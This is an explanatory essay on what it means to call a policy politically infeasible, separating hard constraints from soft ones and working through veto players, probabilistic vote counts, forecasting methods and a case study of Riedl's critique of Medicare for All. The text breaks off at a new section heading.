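# Calling a policy politically infeasible: how to tell a real constraint from a way of blocking ideas

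## What "politically infeasible" can mean

Political feasibility is the chance that a named actor who seriously tries to bring a policy into force and keep it there will succeed within a stated time. Legislators, officials and journalists often call proposals "politically infeasible", usually ones that would change a lot at once, such as a high carbon tax or an international limit on the development of artificial intelligence. Philosophers gave the idea almost no sustained attention until recently, according to Southwood's *The feasibility issue*, and they still disagree about what the word means. The disagreement matters outside philosophy because some people use the verdict to report a real limit on what anyone could get through, while others use it to end the discussion before anyone has looked for the limit.

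Someone might say that the United States could never pass a plan to replace its patchwork of health insurance with a cheaper system that covers everyone. That may be true, but the claim could rest on any of four quite different obstacles.

A technical obstacle exists when nobody knows how to do the thing. That is hardly the problem for American health reform, since Britain runs a publicly funded health service and Switzerland a privately financed insurance system, and Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, cites both as better and cheaper. An economic obstacle is a shortage of money, labour or materials. Silva argues that America's present resources don't prevent reform, though moving from one system to the other would be a separate cost. An administrative obstacle is a problem with the offices, records and staff needed to enrol people and pay hospitals. A political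 obstacle is the refusal of people whose agreement the policy needs. For Silva, this is what holds up American health reform, because of the political culture and the vested interests of some voters, politicians and pressure groups.

The four overlap. A legislator who expects the enrolment system to collapse on its first day has a political reason to vote no, but that reason rests on an administrative problem. In *What is Political About Political Feasibility?*, Erman objects that writers either use "political feasibility" to cover every practical constraint or list it as one more kind, next to economic and psychological feasibility. She proposes looking for a politically mediated pathway from present conditions to the outcome, one that connects what the actor can do, how the measure becomes law, who holds power, and whether people comply afterwards. That seems better than a list, because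 a policy can fail at any point along the pathway. At some points there is a veto holder, a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop the policy. An American health bill meets at least two, the House and the Senate, before it reaches the President.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and two tests

A hard constraint is a limit that no effort can remove, such as a law of logic or physics. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives the example of a theory that promises every citizen more than the average national income. No coalition could deliver that, however large its majority, because citizens cannot all receive more than their average. A soft constraint is a limit that makes success less likely but can change. Examples include public opinion, a party's position, an entrenched institution and a religious custom.

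Timing complicates this division. Lawford-Smith also counts some limits as hard even though they are absolute only for now, such as the size of a budget after all possible begging, stealing and borrowing. Such a limit rules out a plan to build something this year, but not a plan to build it in ten years.

One soft constraint is popularly known as the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians consider acceptable at a given time. Someone who says that a proposal lies outside the window gives useful information about current opinion, but does not explain what would happen if a government pushed for the proposal anyway.

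Gilabert and Lawford-Smith base two tests on the distinction in *Political Feasibility* (2012), and Hamlin quotes both in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). Under the yes-or-no test, it is feasible for an actor to bring about an outcome in given circumstances only if acting to do so doesn't conflict with any hard constraint. Under the test of degree, it is more feasible for one actor to bring about an outcome than for a second actor to bring about another if, given the soft constraints, the first is more likely to succeed if they try.

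Hardly any serious proposal fails the yes-or-no test of feasibility. Universal health insurance passes it, and so would a law moving the American capital to Nebraska. Lawford-Smith says a purely yes-or-no notion would leave feasibility "all but useless in politics". She still wants the test to stay weak, because she thinks nobody should rule out a very good outcome without being fairly sure it is out of reach. In practice, then, feasibility is treated as a matter of degree and weighed against other considerations. A very good outcome with a low chance of success may be worth pursuing when a mediocre one with the same chance is not.

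A person who calls a policy flatly impossible is claiming either that a hard constraint forbids it or that its chance of happening is low. If there is a hard constraint, the person should be able to name it. If the chance is low, people can argue about how low it is.

### The chance of success and the chance of adoption

The test of degree is whether an actor would succeed if it tried. A plain forecast confuses this with whether the actor will try. Southwood points out that Australia will almost certainly not invade Tuvalu, though nobody would call the invasion infeasible. He also gives two policy examples from Australia. The government is strongly disposed not to process and resettle refugees onshore, but it would very probably succeed if it tried. Eradicating recreational drugs, however, is something a government will fail to do no matter how hard it tries.

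Trying has to mean trying properly. Lawford-Smith scores an outcome by the best action open to the actor:

$$\text{feasibility of } O = P(O \mid \text{the best available action})$$

She uses breaking a window as an example. The relevant chance is that of breaking it with a brick, not with a hard stare. On her account, needing a lot of effort doesn't make something less feasible. Betting all your money on black at a casino is very easy but will probably fail, while a reform that would take up a government's whole term may still be likely to succeed.

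How likely a policy is to happen at all, its chance of adoption, depends on the attempt as well:

*chance of adoption = chance that someone tries × chance of success if they try*

Suppose that there is a 5% chance that a president puts a health bill forward in the next four years and fights for it, and that a bill with that backing has a 40% chance of becoming law and lasting. Then 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, a chance of adoption of 2%. (The sum assumes that no such bill passes unless somebody tries, which is close enough to the truth for major legislation.)

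A hospital chain drawing up its ten-year budget needs the 2% figure, the overall chance of adoption, because it has no say in whether anyone introduces the bill and would be unwise to plan around a law that will probably never exist. A president deciding whether to introduce the bill needs the 40% figure, the chance of adoption if it is introduced. The 5% chance of introduction is mostly a forecast of his own decision, so if he gives up because of the 2%, he is counting his own reluctance as evidence that the bill would fail. If he decides to introduce it, the 5% becomes 100% and the chance of adoption becomes 40%.

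The product also doesn't show which factor is small. A different bill that presidents push half the time, with a 4% chance of success at each push, would have the same 2% chance of adoption (0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02). But this bill faces a far more serious obstacle, because it nearly always fails even when a president pushes it. Its supporters need to win votes, while supporters of the first bill mostly need a sponsor.

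The 40% is harder to estimate than it looks because politicians choose when to introduce bills. If presidents have introduced health bills only after landslide victories, the success rate of past bills describes attempts made after landslides, and a president with a thin majority should expect to do worse. He needs an estimate of what would happen if he tried now, and past attempts are evidence for that only to the extent that their circumstances match his. Lawford-Smith allows in a footnote that ordinary conditional probabilities may run into this general kind of problem, and suggests using a counterfactual instead if they do.

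### "They cannot" and "they will not"

*A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) quotes the philosopher David Estlund's standard illustration of the gap between unlikely and infeasible. Dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, but you will almost certainly never do it. Estlund adds that the same is true of some things morality might require. If "it will never happen" were enough to make an act infeasible, anyone could get out of an obligation by stubbornly refusing to fulfill it.

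Lawford-Smith counts other people's motivation as a soft constraint because it is part of the circumstances in which an actor works, but she leaves out the actor's own motivation. Her example is emigration from North Korea. Lifting the exit restrictions is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un because he could do it if he chose. Taking in North Korean immigrants is not very feasible for Australia because any such plan depends on Kim. These judgments do not conflict, since they concern different actors. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* (2024) calls an obstacle like Australia's a "rubber wall", meaning other people's unwillingness, as opposed to a barrier set by the laws of nature.

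This matters most when the speaker also votes on the bill. A campaigner who says the Senate will not pass health reform is describing a soft constraint, but a senator who says the bill cannot pass and plans to vote no is partly describing her own decision. Silva observes that a senator can make a health bill more likely to pass simply by voting for it. She may lose her seat over that vote, but Silva treats that danger as a risk, not as a limit on feasibility. This distinction is defensible as long as anyone predicting how other senators will vote still takes the risk into account.

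The line between cannot and will not is less clear than the chicken dance suggests. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish and so cannot make himself go in to save a drowning man, though he would easily succeed if he tried. On the success-if-tried account, the rescue is feasible, which many people find hard to accept. In *Does “Ought” Imply “Feasible?”*, Southwood gives a political version in which most of the middle-class majority in a money-minded country called Pecunia "cannot bring themselves" to work as hard once progressive taxes cut their gains. It is unclear whether this is more like the phobia or the chicken dance.

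According to Carey, Zofia Stemplowska would decide whether an agent is unable or just unwilling to do something by asking whether any conceivable incentive could get the agent to try, and whether the agent would then be likely to succeed. By that standard, most political refusals are unwillingness. For example, a congressman who would support a bill in return for a bridge in his district was able to support it before anyone offered him the bridge.

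Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, argues that an actor's own motives sometimes count as constraints, and that these motives need not be bad. Well-meaning but cautious actors may fail to cooperate because they have no assurance that others will do their part. He suggests that international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars for this reason. It would be unfair to call this mere unwillingness. But other parties can often provide the missing assurance, so this kind of obstacle seems to be a soft constraint on the group, even if each member feels unable to act.

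All of this assumes that there is someone who can try. In another of Lawford-Smith's examples, a fruit-pickers' union can decide to clear a vineyard before the grapes rot, but separate individuals with no way of deciding together cannot. "The American people could have universal health care if they wanted it" fails this test because it doesn't identify anyone who could make the attempt. Southwood thinks that requiring an agent leaves something out, since it makes sense to ask whether democracy could feasibly come to Equatorial Guinea through a gradual evolution of institutions that no person or body brings about. He is probably right about the word "feasible". But when someone has made a definite proposal, naming who would act on it takes little effort and clarifies a great deal.

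### Getting a policy, keeping it, and waiting for it

Passing a law is only part of success. Lawford-Smith asks whether an actor can reach an outcome and how stable it would be once reached. Wiens rejects the second requirement by pointing out that anyone can balance a spinning top on its point, even though a nudge will send it over. On his view, stability is just a desirable feature of a policy. That is true of a top, but anyone who proposes a new health system intends it to survive the next Congress and start paying hospitals, so it makes sense to count keeping the policy as part of succeeding. The 40% in the example above might consist of a 50% chance of passing and an 80% chance of surviving after that (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). Opponents who predict repeal are disputing the 80% and haven't shown anything about the chance of passing.

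Feasibility also depends on the time frame. Someone who speaks no Portuguese cannot speak it today, but she can enrol in a class now and speak it later. Political feasibility can change over time too. In the General Social Survey, 12.6% of Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1988 and 54.9% did in 2014, according to figures Silva collects, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015.

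According to Silva, Wiens holds that an outcome that becomes feasible later was feasible from the start, through a long and complicated series of steps. On that view, same-sex marriage was already feasible in 1988. Silva replies that much of the change in support came from one generation replacing another, which campaigners in 1988 could not speed up. Even in 2017, the Pew Research Center found 73% support among Millennials but 41% among Americans born between 1928 and 1945. The reply is only half convincing, because Silva concedes that people in every generation also changed their minds, partly through knowing openly gay people, and campaigners can encourage that. Most of the disagreement disappears if the claim specifies both when the attempt starts and when it must succeed. An attempt that began in 1988 was close to hopeless if it had to succeed by 1990, but it had a much better chance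 than almost anyone then supposed if the deadline was 2015.

Legislators can also write the delay into the law itself. Silva describes "sunrise" laws, which pass now but take effect many years later, after likely opponents have had time to adjust or retire. In 2017 the French government announced an end to sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040, a ban that Silva thinks would very probably have failed if it had applied at once. Silva defends judgements of political feasibility about the next few decades, but not about the next several centuries.

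### Two rival accounts

Wiens thinks that analysing feasibility through probabilities starts in the wrong place. He adapts the economists' idea of a production possibility frontier, the limit of what an economy could produce with the inputs it has. He counts technology, institutions and motivation as inputs alongside money, and says that an outcome is feasible only if the available stock of inputs could produce it. A government may be able to expand that stock by using political will to improve institutions, or institutions to cultivate new attitudes, but each conversion has limits and uses up something that was wanted elsewhere. Wiens offers this only as a necessary condition. Southwood shows why it should not be treated as sufficient, since winning ten lotteries in a day is compatible with anybody's resources but is not feasible.

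The demands have to be met together. Suppose, to use Wiens's deliberately artificial numbers, that a reform takes 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A country might be able to raise any one of these but not all four at once.

In the health dispute, this would require the opponent to say what would run out, perhaps legislative time or the goodwill of doctors, and not just that the odds are poor. The supporter would have to show that a single bill could both raise the money and win the votes. It wouldn't be enough to show that a tax could raise the money and that a bill could win the votes, because the bill might lose those votes once it included the tax.

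Silva objects that resources always belong to somebody. A small group of volunteers may have to choose between campaigning on health care and campaigning on the voting system, while a member of Congress needs far less time and money to advance either. That is a fair point and a reason to name the actor on Wiens's account too. Silva also objects that, on Wiens's view, nobody could call a chocolate cake feasible for Sunday without first checking whether the kitchen could make every other dish the cook likes. This is a little unfair to Wiens, much of whose argument is that the ingredients for the one cake must all be in the kitchen at once.

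The other rival view denies that "feasible" has a single meaning. What is feasible depends on what one holds fixed, and people hold different things fixed. Spiekermann, in *Political Feasibility is Political*, notes that some theories take human psychology as it is and let institutions vary, while more utopian ones let psychology vary too. He thinks this choice ultimately rests on values, and asks theorists to state and justify it. Carey argues that people also call things feasible or infeasible for different purposes: to predict, to compare options, to assign blame, or to decide what deserves deliberation. He argues against Southwood's *Feasibility as Deliberation‐Worthiness* (2022), which treats the last of these as the whole point of the concept.

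On this view, two people can disagree about whether health reform is feasible and both be right. One holds fixed the present Senate, its rules and its members' promises, and concludes that the bill cannot pass. The other holds fixed only the Constitution and the size of the economy, and concludes that it can. If they had to state their assumptions, the argument would end, or at least move to whether the Senate is likely to change. But if people may hold anything fixed, they can make any proposal infeasible by holding fixed the votes against it. Spiekermann's demand for reasons guards against this. In a practical dispute, the actor, the deadline and a serious attempt will settle most of what to hold fixed, which is a good reason to include them in the definition.

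### True, supported, or used to stop the discussion

Even when everyone agrees on the meaning, the claim that a policy could never pass raises three questions that have to be answered separately: whether it is true, whether the speaker has supported it, and whether the speaker is using it to stop the discussion.

Southwood distinguishes whether a policy is feasible from whether people judge it to be, because those judgements go wrong in regular ways. People judge a policy infeasible because they think it is unlikely to happen or because they think it is wrong. They also confuse similar policies, for example by calling a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they have only ruled out one without higher petrol prices. People can make these mistakes sincerely, and a claim made without evidence can still happen to be true.

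Whether it is proper to act on a judgement about feasibility also depends on who is acting. Southwood describes a journal editor who doesn't send a paper to Professor Procrastinate because Procrastinate will never finish the review in time. The editor's decision is sensible, but it is rather different for Procrastinate himself to decline on the ground that finishing in time isn't feasible for him, even if he is right about his own habits.

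A blocking use of the label ends examination of a proposal without supporting the claim that it cannot pass, whatever the speaker's motive. It shrinks the option set, the policies that analysts examine and compare before a decision (economists have long disagreed about how far to limit this set to what can pass). For example, a committee chair might announce that universal health insurance is dead on arrival and tell the staff not to estimate its cost. Even if she is right that the votes are not there, she has blocked the proposal, because she has given no vote count, no deadline and no account of who would refuse. The committee never learns whether a modified bill might pass, or how much worse the bills that could pass are than the one she ruled out. A colleague who is just as sure that the bill is hopeless, but who shares the list of senators he bases this on, has not blocked it even if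 he has miscounted, because anyone in the room can check his list.

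## Turning the label into a claim and checking the obstacle

The committee chair who calls universal health insurance "dead on arrival" has told her colleagues almost nothing they can check. To give them a claim they can check, she has to say which policy she means, who would adopt it, by when and with how much effort, what would stop it, and how likely it is to pass anyway. She might say, "Even if the president makes this bill his main priority, the Senate has less than a 10% chance of passing it before the end of next year, because fewer than 60 senators will vote to end debate." Her colleagues can then ask which senators she means, and whether a different bill or a later date would improve the odds.

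### Restating the label

People often call a whole family of proposals infeasible, but legislators vote on a specific bill. "Universal health insurance" could mean a bill that abolishes private insurance or one that adds a public plan alongside it, and a senator might support only the milder bill. Reich and Abril Campos (2020) give a family planning example in *A Guide to Applied Political Analysis for Health Reform*. A programme that includes abortion can expect strong opposition from the Catholic Church, but one that offers only contraception, including natural methods, may meet less. They add that a policy has to be specific enough for people to see how it may affect them. Someone who calls a one-line proposal infeasible is therefore guessing what the bill would say as well as how legislators would vote.

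The claim also has to state how much effort would go into passing the policy, since a president who mentions a health bill in one speech has not seriously tried to pass it. Reich and Abril Campos go further and say that political actors have to create feasibility through deliberate action. If they are right, an analyst who measures support before anyone has campaigned for the bill learns only how much support it starts with.

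Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, argues that an analyst should always be prepared to name the specific political constraints behind a verdict of infeasibility. Some constraints come from limited political resources. Senate leaders, for example, may have time for only one large bill this year. Others concern who may gain and who may lose, as when senators from a state full of insurance offices refuse to back a bill that would close them. The rest come from institutions, such as the 60-vote rule. Majone also complains that people confuse feasibility with political cost. An adviser who tells the president that the health bill is infeasible may only mean that passing it would make the president's party lose the midterm elections.

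People are most reluctant to give the probability. "No chance" can mean 1% or 20%, and plenty of people would work on a bill with a 20% chance. A range will do if a single number seems too precise. Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, treated feasibility as a matter of probabilities that attach to each policy alternative and change over time. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes the political scientist Jonathan Oberlander's warning that people commonly find their own favourite reform to be the most feasible one, so it helps to get a second estimate from someone who dislikes the bill.

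### Finding the veto holders

The next step is to list those who can veto the policy. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) calls them "veto players" and gives a method for counting them. Tsebelis starts with the bodies whose agreement the constitution requires. Where a stable coalition controls one of those bodies, he replaces the body with the coalition's parties, since the majority needs each of them. He then removes any player whose views lie between those of the others, because a change that satisfies the players on both sides will also satisfy the one in the middle.

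For an American health bill, the list starts with the House, the Senate and the President, although two-thirds of both chambers can override the President. American parties are too loosely disciplined for the coalition step to change much. The Senate's rules matter more. Since 1975 it has taken three-fifths of the Senate to end a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to block a vote, so 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support. Because the threshold is a share of the whole Senate, an absent supporter has the same effect as an opponent. Tsebelis uses the filibuster to explain why the political scientist David Mayhew counted about as many significant laws under divided government as when one party held the White House and both chambers. Even a party with that much control usually needs some votes from the other side.

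Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, argues that change becomes harder not only with more veto holders but also as their views move further apart and as each of them becomes more united internally. The last point is less obvious, but a sponsor can look for votes in several parts of a divided Senate and has nowhere to look in one that is united against the bill. Tsebelis leaves courts out of his basic count because they don't have veto power everywhere. An analyst of an American bill should count the Supreme Court, at least if political feasibility includes keeping the law in place after it passes.

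The list also depends on the legislative route. When François Mitterrand was President of France, a right-wing majority tried to enact measures as government ordinances, which needed his signature, and he refused to sign. The majority then introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Tsebelis uses this case to show how a veto player can be removed, but it also matters for forecasting. Someone who had called the measures infeasible because Mitterrand opposed them would have been wrong, since he could block only the ordinances.

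Once the list exists, the analyst records each veto holder's motivations, beliefs and resources, and where the decision will be made. The political scientist Arnold Meltsner recommended this in his 1972 article *Political Feasibility and Policy Analysis*, and he counted information, skill and formal position as resources, as well as money. The UK government's *Understanding political economy analysis and thinking and working politically* adds the question of who lacks power and why, which is useful if those people have time to organise before the deadline.

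It helps to separate what opponents want from what they believe. Suppose two senators oppose the health bill. Senator Adams believes it would bankrupt the rural hospitals in her state. Senator Brown doesn't share that fear, but insurers fund his campaigns. A credible estimate of hospital revenue, or a guaranteed payment to small hospitals, could win Adams over but would not win over Brown. A tally that lists both as "opposed" leaves out their reasons, which are needed to judge whether either vote could change.

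It is hard to learn politicians' real positions because they have reasons to conceal them. A senator who says "never" may mean it, or she may be holding out for concessions. Reich and Abril Campos suggest comparing interviews with public statements, documents and press reports. If a reform is too controversial for anyone to discuss, they suggest asking about past reform attempts instead. They also want analysts to note whom they failed to reach, since one of those people could hold a veto.

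### What would move them, and at what cost

A feasibility judgement needs more than a list of opponents, since the sponsor may be able to change that list. Reich and Abril Campos sort strategies by what they change, which can be the power of the actors, their positions, how many of them take part, or how they see the problem and the solution. For the health bill, the sponsor could help a friendly senator become committee chair, pay the rural hospitals, bring in a doctors' association that has not taken part, or present the bill as a way to cut employers' costs.

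Removing a veto is sometimes easier than persuading its holder. The European Community's Council of Ministers used to decide unanimously, so every government had a veto. In the Single European Act of 1987, the governments agreed to use qualified majorities. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. But the governments first had to agree to give up their vetoes, which can itself be difficult.

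Every strategy has drawbacks, and some may appear late. Reich and Abril Campos point out that compromises made to get a policy adopted can undermine its implementation. If the sponsor wins over the insurers' senators by letting insurers run the enrolment system, the resulting law may enrol few people. Concessions can also conflict with each other. Tsebelis recalls that when President Clinton's health plan reached the committees of Congress, they contemplated so many contradictory changes that the project collapsed. An analyst should therefore assess the concessions together.

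### A vote count

Suppose that the health bill has 52 firm votes in the Senate and needs 60. Another 12 senators are persuadable and the remaining 36 will vote no. The sponsor needs at least 8 of the 12. If each independently says yes with probability 0.4, the chance of passing is

$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\, 0.4^{k}\, 0.6^{12-k} \approx 0.057$$

where *X* is the number of persuadable senators who say yes, and each term in the sum is the chance that exactly *k* of them do. The answer is 5.7%. On average the sponsor would get 4.8 of these votes, which is well short of 8.

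Now suppose that a large insurer collapses, leaving two million people without cover, and that this raises each senator's probability to 0.7. The same sum gives 72%. If there is a 20% chance of such a shock before the vote, the total is

$$0.2 \times 0.72 + 0.8 \times 0.057 \approx 0.19$$

or about 19%. Most of that comes from the shock. An opponent who says that the bill would fail today and a supporter who says that it would pass after a crisis can both be right, and what they really need to discuss is how likely the crisis is. (The 19% is only the chance of winning this vote, not the bill's full chance of adoption.)

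The weakest assumption in the calculation is that senators vote independently. They watch each other, share donors and follow the same leaders. The shock also makes their votes move together. An analyst who ignored this might average the two cases, give every senator a probability of 0.46 and treat their votes as independent. The result would be 13% instead of 19%, even though each senator's individual probability was correct.

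Groups have a larger effect. Suppose that the 12 senators still have the same individual probabilities but decide in blocs, with everyone in a bloc voting the same way:

| How the 12 senators decide | Chance of passing if each bloc or senator says yes with probability 0.4 | Chance of passing if the probability is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 5.7% | 72% |
| Three blocs of four | 35% | 78% |
| Two blocs of six | 16% | 49% |
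| All together | 40% | 70% |

So two analysts can agree about every senator and still disagree about whether the bill has a 6% or a 40% chance of passing. When the expected votes fall well short of what the bill needs, as they do at 0.4, voting together usually helps the bill, because it then needs only one or two lucky results instead of eight separate ones. When the expected votes are just about enough, as at 0.7, voting together can hurt the bill. With two blocs of six, for example, the sponsor needs both. An analyst should therefore find out whom the persuadable senators listen to before assigning any probabilities.

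Some senators may also make their votes conditional on one another, since few want to anger their donors for a bill that fails with 57 votes. Each of the 12 might vote yes only if the bill will reach 60. The count would then stay near 52 until the sponsor could assure all of them at once that it will, and a head count taken before that would make the bill look hopeless.

Firm votes may also be less certain than they look. If each of the 52 has an independent 2% chance of defecting, the sponsor will probably lose at least one, and the chance of passing without a shock falls by more than half, from 5.7% to 2.6%. Hardly anybody would notice an error that small in a list of names.

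The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the effect of concessions. Winning over one persuadable senator for certain raises the chance without a shock from 5.7% to about 10%, and winning over four raises it to 41%. But a concession that wins one persuadable senator and loses one firm supporter lowers it to 2.9%, because there are still 52 certain votes but only 11 persuadable senators left to provide the other 8.

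The chance of passing also depends on the deadline. If the vote is next week, there is hardly any time for a shock, and the chance of passing is close to 5.7%. If the 20% chance of a shock covers one two-year Congress, the chance of passing in that Congress is 19%. If the sponsor can wait through three Congresses for the right moment, with the same odds in each, the chance of at least one shock is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and the chance of passing rises to about 38%.

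This assumes that the Senate stays the same for six years, which it won't. If supporters of the bill take four seats from its opponents, the sponsor needs only 4 of the 12 persuadable senators, and her chance is 77% even without a shock. If they lose five firm seats to opponents, all 12 together would bring the total to just 59 votes. Whether the bill could ever pass depends on future elections, so a list of current senators is weak evidence that it never could.

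### Structured methods and their track records

Probabilities like 0.4 and 0.7 usually come from someone who knows the senators. Several structured methods are meant to improve on that person's judgment, but there is less evidence that they work than their users sometimes suggest.

The simplest method is actor scoring. In the version that Reich and Abril Campos teach, analysts use interviews, documents and press reports to rate each stakeholder's position from strong support to strong opposition and its power as high, medium or low. Software called PolicyMaker can turn the ratings into a political map. Reich and Abril Campos acknowledge that choosing and rating the stakeholders are both subjective, and that having a team do it may only produce "shared subjectivity". They also say that nobody has systematically evaluated the different approaches to stakeholder analysis. They list cases where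 reformers used political analysis successfully, in Mexico and Turkey, and one where they used it without success, in the Dominican Republic. But a reform can pass after a poor analysis and fail after a good one, so these cases are weak evidence of accuracy. Scoring is a good way to find out whom to talk to, but it is too crude for deciding between estimates of 6% and 19%.

Expert panels produce actual probabilities. Dror proposed using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. He wanted them to consider the main actors' abilities and intentions, their effects on one another, the rules they work under and public opinion. These inputs are much the same as in actor scoring, but the experts combine them in their heads.

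A panel can have a track record only if someone records how accurate its forecasts are. According to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015), the American intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, asked academics in 2010 for ways to improve forecasts by mathematically combining many independent judgements. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Don Moore responded with the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. They recruited roughly 3,000 amateurs, and in the second year they put the most accurate 2% into teams of "super-forecasters". A health committee could likewise give more weight to people whose past forecasts were accurate. Their judgements would need to be independent, because averaging cancels people's errors only if they make different ones. Twelve lobbyists who read the same newsletter are likely to share many of the same errors, so averaging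 their forecasts would be little better than asking one of them.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has the most impressive figure, a claimed accuracy of 90%. His bargaining model takes estimates of what outcome each player wants, how much influence the player has and how much the player cares about the issue, then simulates how the players pressure each other and make deals. He thinks experts are needed for the facts but have no special talent for turning them into forecasts, so he leaves that part to the model. The 90% claim was reported by the host of his 2009 book talk, in the Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game*. She also credited him with predicting who would succeed Brezhnev and how Britain and the IRA would carry out the Good Friday Agreement.

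That figure has support beyond his own word. An article from the Hoover Institution quotes Stanley Feder, a former senior CIA analyst, who says the agency tested the model on scores of issues before the events happened and found it right 90% of the time. This is much better evidence than a list of remembered successes, because the forecasts came first and someone other than the inventor checked them. Still, the CIA was a user of the model, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. For some of the forecasts, the agency has released the question but not the year.

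More importantly, the 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well area specialists would do if they answered the same questions just as precisely. If most of the issues had a fairly obvious answer, an attentive newspaper reader might have scored nearly as well. Most ambitious bills fail, so someone who always predicts failure will have an excellent record but won't help anyone find the exceptions. *The New Nostradamus*, a forum post that quotes a magazine profile of Bueno de Mesquita, mentions another evaluation, of his real-time forecasts of 21 European Community decisions. That sample is small enough that a method that is right 87% of the time would get all 21 right about one time in twenty.

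All of these methods can produce forecasts about political feasibility that nobody can check. If the panel says that a health bill has a 40% chance with a president's full backing, and no president backs one, nobody learns whether 40% was right. A good record on ordinary forecasts is some evidence of skill at harder, conditional forecasts like this, but it doesn't test that skill directly.

For a single vote in one chamber, it makes sense to begin by counting the likely votes, then use actor scoring to find the blocs and ask a panel with a forecasting track record for the probabilities. The bargaining model seems better suited to questions with many possible answers, such as how large a subsidy several parties will settle on.

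### A supported claim: Riedl on progressive programmes

*The Progressives' Empty Policy Agenda* (Riedl, 2022) is a good example of calling policies unworkable and giving reasons. Riedl, an economist at the Manhattan Institute who used to work for the Republican senator Rob Portman, examines four goals of the American left: Medicare for All, which would replace private health insurance with a single federal plan; much higher taxes on the rich; large defence cuts; and the Green New Deal. She argues that nobody has written serious legislation for any of them, so the movement could not enact its agenda no matter how many elections it won.

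Her evidence on Medicare for All is the strongest. The two main bills, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Pramila Jayapal, describe generous benefits but let the health secretary set what doctors and hospitals are paid. The phrase "The Secretary shall" appears 62 times in the Sanders bill. Neither bill contains a tax, though the programme would cost the federal government $32 trillion over ten years. A financing plan from Sanders's 2020 campaign covered $13 trillion of that. Vermont passed a law in 2011 to create its own single-payer system and gave up in 2014 because it could not design a tax its voters would accept.

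She then adds up the proposals for taxing the rich, which include higher income taxes, a wealth tax and a 77% estate tax. Together they would raise $10.8 trillion over a decade, before accounting for tax avoidance. That is about a third of the cost of Medicare for All alone. She also cites a 333-word bill that cuts $100 billion from defence without specifying which forces or weapons should go. The Green New Deal was a non-binding resolution that set goals.

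Riedl isn't using the label to block ideas here, since she names the bills, quotes them and gives figures that a supporter could dispute line by line. She is less careful when she explains why the details are missing, saying that progressive experts "surely" looked into them and then likely gave up. Perhaps some did, but drafting a tax takes a lot of work and gives opponents something to attack, so sponsors who don't expect a vote soon have good reason to put it off even if a workable tax exists. The bill's poor prospects could therefore help explain why the tax is missing, as well as result from its absence.

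Supporters of Medicare for All reply, in arguments that Riedl's own account partly includes, that Canada and Europe provide better care for less money and that a single payer would save on profits and overheads. They can add that the $32 trillion is mostly not new spending. Riedl describes it as money that would otherwise go on private premiums, patients' own payments and state programmes, which a federal tax would replace. They can also defend leaving prices to the health secretary, because the Sanders bill tells the secretary to take existing Medicare rates into account, which provides a starting point. The gaps did not prevent analysis either, since the Congressional Budget Office built its own models of a single-payer system.

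The reply answers the charge that there is nothing to discuss, but it doesn't supply the tax that would replace premiums. Some of the Budget Office's results were also unwelcome to supporters. It found that total health spending might rise and that patients might face more delays. Replacing premiums with taxes also leaves some people worse off, even if the average household breaks even. Riedl points to the 80.5 million people on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, who already receive mostly free care and could face new taxes.

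Riedl gives four reasons why progressive plans fail: internal contradictions, unworkable operations, political infeasibility and bad arithmetic. Her case is easier to judge if we examine the political part separately. The arithmetic is a strong argument against a version of the policy in which only the rich pay, because no majority in Congress could make $10.8 trillion cover $32 trillion. It doesn't rule out a version in which everybody pays, because a country could levy the enormous taxes needed. Riedl cites an estimate by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget that either a 32% payroll tax or a 42% value-added tax would be enough.

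The missing instructions are a drafting and administrative problem, and staff can fix at least some of it with time and money. In the defence case, they hardly prevent passage, because Congress could pass a 333-word bill and leave the defence secretary to find the savings. Riedl may be right that this would be a terrible way to run an army, but that is an objection to the policy's merits rather than its political feasibility.

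The remaining claim is that too few legislators would vote for the taxes. Vermont is evidence for this, because its government wanted single-payer, tried to finance it and failed, in one of the most left-wing states in the country. But Vermont is only one state, and it has less control over federal health money than Congress does. Riedl also notes that the Democrats could not raise income taxes even on the wealthy while they held the White House and both chambers of Congress. A bipartisan majority also rejected Sanders's proposal to cut defence spending by 10%.

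Her most direct evidence is in the introduction, where she uses it to show how popular the idea has become. Besides Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, she counts at least 13 Democratic senators and 122 House members who endorsed Medicare for All. That makes about 15 senators, when a bill facing a filibuster needs 60, and a House majority is 218. Some others would probably have voted for it without endorsing it. Even so, the sponsors were much further from passing it than in the example with 52 firm votes, and "Congress will not pass this bill in the next two years, even if its sponsors push hard" would have been a safe claim in 2022. The "no matter how many elections" claim is different, because winning enough elections would change the number of senators who endorse it. To test that claim, supporters would have to publish a bill that includes the taxes and see how many of the 15 still endorsed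 it.

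## How often judgements of political impossibility are wrong

Nobody knows how often people are wrong when they call a policy politically impossible. In 2022, it was safe to say that Congress would not pass Medicare for All within two years, because anyone could count the endorsements. Many other judgements rest on a hunch about what voters will accept, and politicians often misjudge voters badly. But most proposals fail, even popular ones, so pessimists are often right anyway. Measuring the error rate would require collecting judgements before their outcomes were known, and most of the available evidence is less direct.

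### What politicians think voters want

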